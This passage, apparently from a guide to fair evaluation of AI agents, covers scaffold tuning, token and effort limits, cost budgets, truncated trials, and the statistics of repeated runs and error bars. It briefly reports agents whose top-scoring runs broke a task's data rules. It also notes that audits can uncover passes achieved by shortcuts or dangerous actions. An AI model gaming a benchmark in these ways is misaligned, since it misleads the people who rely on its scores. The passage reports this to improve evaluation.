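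An evaluator therefore needs a rule for what counts as a legitimate improvement. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts API settings that are available to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. He rejects scaffolds that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. Under this rule, different models can run with different settings, provided the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

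The evaluator should also spend the same effort on each model. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. Even without deliberate tuning, a popular model gets more attempts, and Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists each model only with its best-scoring scaffold. Suppose two models are equally good in every scaffold, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one model has a single entry and the other has ten, the best of the ten will be about 3 points higher than the single entry on average.

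One solution is to choose a small set of scaffolds in advance and run every model in all of them. The set could include a simple open-source scaffold and the main commercial ones, as long as they support every model. The evaluator tries the same number of prompts and settings for each model on practice tasks, picks the best setup, and freezes it before running the benchmark, so the choice can't depend on a lucky benchmark score. An open-weight model without a well-developed scaffold of its own then has as many setups tried as a closed model that comes with one.

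## Whether equal token limits give equal budgets

Papers that use the same prompt for every model usually use the same token limit too. The stated number could refer to any of several limits, and even a precisely defined limit allows some models to do much more work than others.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it covers | What happens when an agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Response limit | The tokens a model writes in one reply | The reply stops, possibly in the middle of a tool call |
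| Context window | Everything the model reads and writes in one request | The reply stops, unless the scaffold has already shortened the conversation |
| Trial limit | All the tokens in one trial | The scaffold ends the trial, and the grader examines whatever the agent has produced |
| Step limit | The number of model calls or tool calls in one trial | The same |

GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply and has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which OpenAI allows at most 922,000 for input.

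The response limit applies to each step separately, so an agent with a limit of 10,000 tokens can still write 500,000 over 50 steps. If the limit cuts off a tool call, the developer has to repeat the request with a higher limit, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. A scaffold that doesn't retry this way may record the truncated call as a formatting mistake by the model.

A trial can also exceed the limit its scaffold sets. In *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, the scaffold checks the budget only between calls, so one long reply can exceed the budget. At the next check, the scaffold stops the agent and grades its work as it stands.

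Evaluators also differ in how they count the tokens in a trial. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example in which an agent makes three requests, writing 15,000 tokens and receiving 4,000 tokens of tool results, for 19,000 new tokens. But the scaffold sends the whole conversation with each request, so the input and output of all three requests add up to about 35,800 tokens. With a trial limit of 20,000, this agent would finish if only new tokens counted, but would be stopped before its final report if the full input and output of every request counted.

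The gap widens as the conversation grows. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, raising the message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use by a larger factor than the limit.

### Why the same number leaves different amounts of room

Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said the new tokenizer produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6's, depending on the content. Suppose two models write the same program, which takes 7,500 tokens with the first model's tokenizer and 1.35 times as many, or 10,125, with the second's. A response limit of 10,000 tokens lets the first model finish but cuts off the second just before the end. If the missing lines include the marker that closes the code, the scaffold may not find a program.

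The ratio between two models' token counts for the same input varies too much for evaluators to correct the limit with a single factor. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted 7,335 tokens for a system prompt with Opus 4.7 and 5,039 with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was 1.08. These figures compare two models from one company, so they don't show how Claude's tokenizer compares with those of open-weight models. Evaluators can measure that by counting the tokens in a sample of the benchmark's texts with each model's tokenizer.

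Reasoning also counts toward the response limit at both Anthropic and OpenAI, even when the API doesn't show it to the user. In *Responses API* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that some models used the entire limit on reasoning and returned no answer. A scaffold that reads only the answer would record a blank answer in these cases.

This matters for the recipe of Hossen and colleagues, which limited each call to 10,000 tokens for all four open-weight models. If the host counted reasoning tokens toward the limit, DeepSeek-v4 Pro had to fit both its reasoning and its program within it, while Llama-3.3 70B, which doesn't reason separately, could use all 10,000 tokens for the plan and program.

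Some models also write far more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports average output lengths from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus when neither had a tight limit. The researchers then applied lower limits to the same saved outputs, so random differences between runs could not affect the comparison. More concise models tended to lose less accuracy.

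Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models on single questions. With the same limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond science questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B did so on 0.5%. The limit therefore determined most of Qwen's results but hardly affected LLaMA's.

A higher token limit can raise a score substantially. In *CurveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about nested curves, doubling the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking from 2.8% to 21.7% on the easier set. On the harder set, accuracy rose only from 4.6% to 7.9%.

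### Effort levels instead of thinking budgets

Evaluators could once limit reasoning separately on many closed models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accepted a thinking budget, a maximum number of tokens for its reasoning. Opus 4.7 no longer accepts one and instead uses adaptive thinking, in which the model determines for each request whether to reason and for how long. Developers can influence this with a reasoning-effort setting, from "low" to "max".

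Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so two trials at the same level can use very different numbers of tokens. The setting affects tool use as well as reasoning. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and combine several operations in one.

Old scripts may still set a thinking budget. OpenRouter accepts its own version of that setting for Opus 4.7 but ignores it, as it does with temperature. Amazon Bedrock returns an error if a request for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a thinking budget, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

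The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning, even for models from one company. Anthropic says that a level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as the same level on Sonnet 5. OpenAI advises developers who move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 to try their current level and the one below it. Setting every model to "high" therefore doesn't equalize how much they reason.

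Leaving the setting out doesn't solve the problem, because the defaults differ:

| Model | What the evaluator can set | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Effort from "none" to "max" | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Effort from "low" to "max"; thinking is always on | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Effort from "low" to "max"; thinking is always on | medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Thinking level from "minimal" to "high" | medium |
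| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Thinking level from "low" to "high" | high |
| Open-weight models hosted by Together AI | Depends on the model: nothing, an on/off switch, or effort from "low" to "high" | Depends on the model |

The Gemini rows come from Google Cloud. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro still takes a thinking budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens. Together AI describes the three types of open-weight model in the last row. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own server can also stop the reasoning after a chosen number of tokens and make the model answer, a limit that no effort level on a closed model reproduces.

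Evaluators can still set a response limit on these models, and the scaffold can enforce a trial or step limit on any model. Anthropic offers task budgets, which show Claude a running countdown of tokens so that it can finish before they run out. Claude may exceed the budget, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 don't support the feature. A scaffold can give every model the same warning by writing the remaining budget into the conversation, as Epoch AI's does.

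### Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench's maintainers tried to stop resource limits from causing failures in version 4.0, but the response limit still affected one model. In its leaderboard run, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded both its response limit and the eight-hour time limit.

Willison notes that Sonnet 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, but the maintainers had not enabled that setting, which they say "may help". The model's score on version 4.0 therefore reflects both its ability and a setting in the evaluation software, and only a run with the higher limit could show how much the setting affected the score.

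The case also shows why the problem with equal limits is easy to miss. Opus 5 had the same eight-hour limit and used less than a third of the tokens, so an evaluator who had tested the setup only on Opus 5 might have considered it generous.

### Equal tokens, money, time or steps

An evaluator who wants equal budgets has to choose what to make equal. Each choice has its own bias:

| What is equal | Which agents it favours | Self-hosted models compared with API models |
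|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Those that write little, and those with expensive tokens | Evaluators can see all the tokens on their own server, but must rely on the company's count of hidden reasoning on an API |
| Money | Those with cheap tokens | An API has a published price, while the cost of a server depends on how fully the evaluator uses it |
| Time | Those on fast hardware | Evaluators choose their own chips, but API speed also depends on other customers |
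| Steps | Those that do more in each step | The hosting makes little difference |

An equal token limit counts a token from a small open-weight model the same as one from the most expensive closed model. If the small model's tokens cost a tenth as much, a customer could use it to generate ten times as many tokens for the same money, or run it ten times and keep a solution that passes the tests.

Dollar limits account for differences in both price and tokenizer between models, which is why *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, uses them for each trial. *APEX-Accounting* tested five models with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50. Scores rose with the budget, but by very different amounts. At $50, the models used only 64.7% of the budget on average, and the limit constrained between 0% and 16.9% of runs, depending on the model. Scores at such a high limit therefore mostly measure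 the agents' capability rather than their cost efficiency.

But the cost of the same agent's trial can vary with caching and the service tier. Suppose an agent based on GPT-6 Astra rereads 1 million tokens from the cache, adds 100,000 new ones to it and writes 50,000. At OpenAI's standard prices, the trial costs $1.00 + $1.25 + $2.50 = $4.75. Without caching, the same 1.1 million input tokens cost $11.00 and the trial costs $13.50, so a $10 limit would stop the agent only when caching is off. OpenAI's slower Flex service halves the price, and its fast mode doubles it.

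Costs are even less certain on a private server. If the server rents for $24 an hour, a trial that uses all of it for an hour costs $24. If 30 trials share the server and each takes two hours, each trial costs $1.60. An evaluator could therefore make an open-weight model look cheap or expensive by changing how many trials share the server, even if the model's output stays the same. The evaluator can avoid this by using a public hosting price for the model, even if the evaluation runs on a private server.

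*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. In its reanalysis of data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reported costs differed from estimates based on standard token prices by a factor of up to 11.7.

Equal time is the right budget when a customer is waiting for an answer, but the scores then depend partly on how fast each model is served, as with the container time limits described earlier. Users of some closed APIs can pay for faster service.

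Equal step limits avoid these problems with prices and speed, but a step has no standard size. One agent may search, edit and test in a single command, while another uses three commands. Scaffolds may also define a step differently. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, states that its comparisons between scaffolds are only indicative because each scaffold counts steps and tokens in its own units.

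Equal money is usually the most useful of the four for choosing a product, provided the evaluator publishes prices and token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost later. To study what models can do, it is better to set limits that agents rarely reach and report how much each agent used.

A model that uses few tokens isn't necessarily efficient. In *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick used almost no tokens on one group of tasks and met none of the eight objectives, which suggests that it stopped early.

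### Scores at every budget

An evaluator doesn't have to choose a single limit. A curve of scores against budgets shows which agent is best at each level of spending, and a single run with a high limit provides enough data to draw it. If N is the number of trials, sᵢ is the final score of trial i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it reached that score, the average score at a budget of t tokens is

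S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where the last factor is 1 if the agent reached the score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of five trials succeed, after 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 4 million.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used this method on six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They first converted the limits of earlier evaluations into tokens. For example, 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench to about 7.3 million. They then measured how much the models gained from larger budgets:

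| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

The usual budget was therefore adequate for SWE-Bench Pro but not for FrontierMath. The large spreads on the first two benchmarks suggest that a higher limit would help some models much more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, so a low limit would understate how much the newer models had improved. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the study included no open-weight models.

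The gains also depend on generous rules. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per trial and got credit for the best one. In half the trials, they also learned whether each answer was correct. A user who needs one answer would get less from the extra tokens.

Even the amount of reasoning was hard to match. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and treated both as high effort. This is less of a problem because the curves show the tokens each model used.

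Rankings can change along such a curve, so the result of a comparison at a single limit can depend on which limit was chosen. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with a limit of 256 tokens. At 512 tokens, GPT-OSS led by 79.2% to 76.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it stayed ahead at higher limits.

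Evaluators who plot score against token budget from one long run assume that agents would have worked the same way under a lower limit. This is reasonable if the agents don't know the limit. If the scaffold shows a countdown, an agent with 1 million tokens may choose a quicker approach than one with 10 million, so evaluators have to run each budget separately.

Comparing short and long trials at the same budget doesn't show the effect of changing the budget. Harder tasks take more tokens and fail more often, so the comparison could wrongly suggest that extra tokens lower scores. In *APEX-Accounting*, larger budgets raised scores, but within any one budget the tasks that used more tokens tended to have lower scores.

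The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both measures. It uses the accuracy of each agent's best run, which favours agents that were lucky. Srinivasan examined 35 steps from one agent on a frontier to the next more expensive one, across seven benchmarks. For 27 of them, the data were not enough to establish statistically that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

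### Counting trials that reach a limit

The treatment of truncated trials, which a limit ended before the agent had finished, can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks each:

| | Passed | Failed | Truncated | Score if truncated trials count as failures | Score without truncated trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 71% |
| Agent B | 66 | 33 | 1 | 66% | 67% |

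Leaving out the truncated trials puts A ahead but inflates its score, because hard tasks are more likely to exceed the limit. The evaluator could instead compare the agents only on tasks that both finished, but few tasks may remain. Guedes de Souza and Panisson had only 71 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions left when they did this for four models with a 4,096-token limit. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS 20B came first on the full set with about 71%, but Qwen-3 32B came first on the problems that every model had finished.

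The main score should include every trial, and a trial cut short by a limit should be graded on the agent's work at that point. An agent may have repaired the code before it ran out of tokens, and a buyer with that budget would have received the repair. The evaluator should also report, next to the score, how many of each model's trials each kind of limit cut short. Some agent software, such as Strands Agents, makes this easy by recording different stop reasons for the response limit, the total tokens, the number of turns and the context window.

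When the response limit cuts off a reply in the middle of a tool call, the agent still has budget left for the trial. The scaffold can repeat the request with a higher limit, as long as it does so for every model and counts the extra tokens.

If one model has many more truncated trials than another, the evaluator should raise the limit and run both models on all the tasks again. Rerunning only the truncated trials would give extra chances to the model that had more of them. The evaluator can avoid a full rerun by saving each agent's conversation and container when it reaches the limit and continuing the trial from there.

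## How many runs a comparison needs

A fixed seed can make a score repeatable without making it accurate. If an agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks on average but scores 62% with seed 42, ten identical reruns will still average 62%. To get a better estimate, the evaluator has to let the random choices vary between runs and average the scores.

A score can be uncertain even if the agent has no randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that always give the same answers to the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Either score would typically change by about 5 on another set of 100 equally good questions, so the two-point gap is no reason to prefer the second model.

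*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses another true-or-false test to show that lowering the temperature can increase the variance that repeated runs can't reduce. Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The answers stop varying between runs, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

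A shared seed can reduce the number of runs needed to compare closely related models, but it doesn't make a comparison of different models fair. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used the same random numbers to compare models with a common vocabulary. They needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models were very similar, but the benefit disappeared when the models were very different. They tested only single questions, whereas two agents' conversations soon diverge, after which the same random number applies to unrelated choices.

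### Variation between runs and between tasks

Let pᵢ be the probability that an agent solves task i. With N tasks and m independent runs, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = (1/N) · [Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/m].

Var(pᵢ) is the variation between tasks, since some are harder for the agent than others. The variance of a single trial is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time and zero for one it always or never solves. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

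Whether the first term counts as an error depends on the question. If the evaluator wants to know how well the agent does on these particular tasks, only the second term matters, because the tasks are fixed. If the benchmark stands for a wider class of work, such as repairing Python projects, both terms matter, because other tasks would have given a different score.

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks, of which an agent always solves 150, never solves 150 and solves the other 200 half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, Var(pᵢ) is 0.15 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.10. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

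| Tasks | Runs | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for this kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.41 points | 2.24 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 500 | unlimited | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 of the same mix | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The 1.41 points in the first row are close to the median of 1.5 in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments. Running 500 new tasks once reduces the error in the last column more than running the same 500 tasks a second time, at the same cost.

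Even unlimited runs would reduce that error by only 23% here. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same limit for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. The largest possible reduction was 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation to average out. These models wrote single programs at a temperature of 0.3, and agents may well vary more.

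A common mistake is to treat every trial as a separate task. Ten runs of 500 tasks make 5,000 trials, for which this method gives a standard error of 0.71 points. The correct figure in the table is 0.45 for the same 500 tasks and 1.79 for new ones. Zhou and colleagues found that this method gave error bars about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for a fixed set.

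Wang argues that error bars should nearly always include the variation between tasks, and criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for counting only the variation between runs. Wang's argument holds for claims about general ability, but a team checking whether a new prompt changed the score on its own test set can reasonably treat the tasks as fixed.

### Error bars and paired differences

For a single run that scores s on N tasks, Miller recommends reporting the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/N), beside the score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so a score of 50% on 500 tasks has an interval from 45.6% to 54.4%. With several runs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the tasks' average scores across runs, divided by √N.

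These intervals are too pessimistic for comparing two agents that attempted the same tasks. Suppose agents A and B each run once on 500 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 195 | 70 |
| A fails | 55 | 180 |

A scores 53% and B 50% on the same tasks. If they had attempted different tasks, the 3-point gap would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Miller takes the difference on each task, which is 1, 0 or −1, and calculates the standard error of the average difference. That gives 2.2 points and an interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so the gap could still be due to chance. Pairing the results this way reduces the standard error by about 30% without extra trials.

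Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. The same tasks are hard for most models, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's, while the variation between runs remains. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that most of the remaining variation came from the runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

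Readers can apply a rule of thumb from the same study to published results. For single runs, the standard error of a paired difference is often about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On 500 tasks with scores near 50%, that error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points is not significant.

### Small benchmarks and related tasks

The usual formula fails on small benchmarks. If an agent solves all of 20 tasks, s(1 − s) is zero and the formula gives an error of zero, as though the agent could never fail. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for such cases, and both have a lower end of about 84% here. The formula also understates the error for less extreme scores, though to a smaller degree. In simulations with 100 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Many agent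 benchmarks are in this size range, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. When several questions concern the same text, a model that misunderstands the text may get them all wrong, so the questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller groups related questions into clusters and adds the correlations within each cluster to the variance. On one reading benchmark, this tripled the standard error.

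The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, but their results are not strongly clustered by project. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) analysed 129 public submissions and found that differences between projects typically accounted for 3.4% of the variance in results. Clustering matters more when an evaluator runs only a subset of the tasks. The score on 40 tasks chosen at random had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two projects. Choosing projects with equal probability regardless of their size also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points.

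### Runs needed for a given gap

An evaluator can calculate the number of runs in advance. Suppose each agent's score has a standard deviation of s between runs. The average of n runs then has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two agents' averages has one of s√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true gap d were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

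d = (1.96 + 0.84) · s√(2/n).

Solving for n, and writing z(α/2) for 1.96 and z(β) for 0.84, gives

n = 2 · (z(α/2) + z(β))² · s²/d² ≈ 15.7 · s²/d².

With s = 1.5 points and d = 2 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Halving the gap to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, or 36 runs. These figures match the table in which Bjarnason and colleagues give the runs per agent for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments:

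| True gap | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula requires a value for s, and two runs are enough for a reasonable estimate if the results of individual tasks are available. Half the share of tasks whose result changed between the two runs estimates the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If 100 of 500 results changed, the estimated average is 0.10 and s is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. This estimate is much more precise than a standard deviation calculated from the two total scores.

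Comparing agents on a single task takes more runs because there are no other tasks to average over. For the flight-delay program described earlier, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that distinguishing the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

The run-count table treats the tasks as fixed. To claim that A is better at this kind of task, the evaluator also needs enough tasks, and Miller gives a formula for that number:

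N = (z(α/2) + z(β))² · [Var(pᵢᴬ − pᵢᴮ) + (wᴬ + wᴮ)/m]/d²,

where w is each agent's average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Suppose w is 0.10 for both agents and the difference between their success probabilities has a variance of 0.05 across tasks. Detecting a 2-point gap then takes about 4,900 tasks with one run, 1,400 with ten runs and 980 with unlimited runs. No amount of repetition on 500 tasks would be enough.

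Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, after calculating that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969. The calculation contains an error, and its stated assumptions give 727. The advice is still sensible, because the example assumes no variation between runs, and any variation would raise the number of questions needed.

The same limit applies to studies that repeat something other than tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compared scaffolds before and after revision in 27 independent series and could reliably detect an average gain of about 6.5 points or more. Unlimited repeats of each scaffold would lower that minimum to 5.9 points under one assumption about the noise and 2.1 under another. Reliably detecting a small gain would require more series.

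### When one run is enough

One run per agent is enough to detect a 10-point gap on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where the rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.2 points. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same rule gives 6.2 points, so a 10-point lead from one run would not be significant.

A single success can be enough if the claim is only that an agent can do something. As Wang notes, nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. A single run is also fine for checking that the scaffold and grader work, as long as nobody publishes the score as a comparison.

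### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also show what happens when a user can try several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks, whereas pass^k requires all k to succeed. For a task with c successes in m trials, the estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 trials and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

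Counting combinations gives an unbiased estimate of pass^k, though it requires at least k trials per task. Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.6³ = 21.6% for pass^3, but this method overestimates on average because 0.6 is itself an estimate.

The trials have to be independent. If all ten used the same seed on a deterministic set-up, c would always be 0 or 10, so pass^k would equal pass@1 for every k and an erratic agent would look perfectly reliable.

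Pass@k is useful to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded, for instance by running tests. Bjarnason and colleagues found that allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate by up to 24.9 points. Someone whose agent issues refunds to customers cares more about pass^k, because each failure does damage that a later success may not undo.

Keeping the best of several attempts can also select for cheating. Of the 312 repeated runs in the first set by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. When such runs were excluded, keeping the best of three attempts still reliably improved the program, even though three runs were too few to rank the agents.

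### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting a single number for consistency alongside accuracy. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in trial results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = Var(pᵢ)/(Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))).

It is 1 if each task always gives the same result and some tasks pass while others fail, and 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing each task. For the 500-task example above, it is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

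The researchers ran agents 64 times on each question from GAIA and from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The table shows their results for two models with web search. The last column, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), follows from their published figures:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
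| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

On GAIA, GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's (last column), although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it was more consistent. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its results were consistent, but its ICC was low because its results differed little between questions. The ICC therefore depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. The variance between trials, which the researchers also recommend reporting, and pass^k are safer measures for comparing agents' consistency.

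The ICC also comes out too high with few trials. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64, probably because the researchers estimated Var(pᵢ) from each question's observed average, which still contains some sampling noise. Zhou and colleagues subtract that noise and find that two or three runs give a usable estimate.

### What to do when runs cost too much

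Running two agents nine times each on 500 tasks takes 9,000 trials, which cost $9,000 at a dollar per trial. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this cost is an obstacle for academic groups. But a smaller budget limits what an evaluator can claim, and some ways of saving money lose much less information than others.

It is usually better to run every available task once before repeating any. In the earlier example, running 50 random tasks ten times each takes as many runs as running all 500 once, but the standard error for this kind of task rises from 2.2 to 5.7 points. Repetition becomes worthwhile sooner if new tasks are expensive to write. On the programming problems of Zhou and colleagues, five runs per problem would be the best use of money if a new problem cost about as much as 70 to 90 trials.

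If the benchmark is fixed, the evaluator can concentrate the extra runs on uncertain tasks. In the example, five runs of the 200 uncertain tasks and one run of the other 300 take 1,300 trials and measure the score on these 500 tasks as precisely as 2,500 trials spread evenly. However, it is hard to know which tasks are uncertain. A task with an 80% success rate passes two trials in a row 64% of the time and would then look certain. If the evaluator stopped there and recorded 100%, the score would be too high. It is safer to choose the uncertain tasks from earlier results and calculate the score only from new trials, with at least one for every task. If no earlier results exist, running the trials to get them may use up most of the saving.

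The cheapest option is to run each agent once and claim only large differences. The evaluator works out the smallest detectable gap beforehand and reports any smaller gap as a tie. Much of a leaderboard could then be tied. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, even with five runs of each. But a tie is still useful to a buyer, who can choose the cheaper agent.

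### Errors that every run shares

All these calculations assume that errors differ from run to run and tend to cancel out. If a tight memory limit or an unsuitable prompt lowers an agent's score by 3 points in every run, the average is also 3 points too low. With 36 runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for a fixed benchmark is only about half a point either way. An agent that should score 60% would get an interval from about 56.5% to 57.5%, which misses the correct score but looks more trustworthy because it is narrow.

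More runs do not remove the hosting faults that Epoch AI found. If a provider cuts off long answers, it does so in every run.

A shared error cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both agents equally, which is doubtful when one is an open-weight model on a rented server and the other is a closed model on its developer's API. To find such errors, the evaluator has to vary the suspected cause. For example, an evaluator who can run the open-weight model ten times would detect a difference between two providers by doing five runs on each, but not by doing all ten on one.

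## What to record so that others can check a comparison

An outsider who suspects such an error often can't check for it, because the published report leaves out the details needed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. They spent an afternoon on both reports and the benchmark's code and still didn't know which score to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, and it was unclear which version of the official scaffold was involved.

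### Rerunning, regrading and auditing

Other people can check a result by rerunning the evaluation so that the agent attempts the tasks again, regrading the work the agent left behind, or reading the trajectories to audit how it passed or failed.

A rerun tests the whole evaluation, but it needs the same model and costs about as much as the original. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, or about $1.84 each. It published all its logs, so anyone can audit those trials without paying for new ones.

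Regrading usually requires the agent's finished files or the final state of its database, not just the trajectory. It also requires that the original grader did not influence the trial. If an agent learns during the trial whether its answer is correct, as some did in the token-budget study by McFadyen and colleagues, a corrected grader might have led it to act differently.

An audit can reveal problems that regrading with the same rules would miss. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The agent failed under the benchmark's rules, but its solution was better for the customer. A pass can also hide a shortcut or a dangerous action, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

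Which checks remain possible depends on how the evaluator reached the model:

| | Open-weight model on the evaluator's hardware | Open-weight model from a provider | Closed model after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
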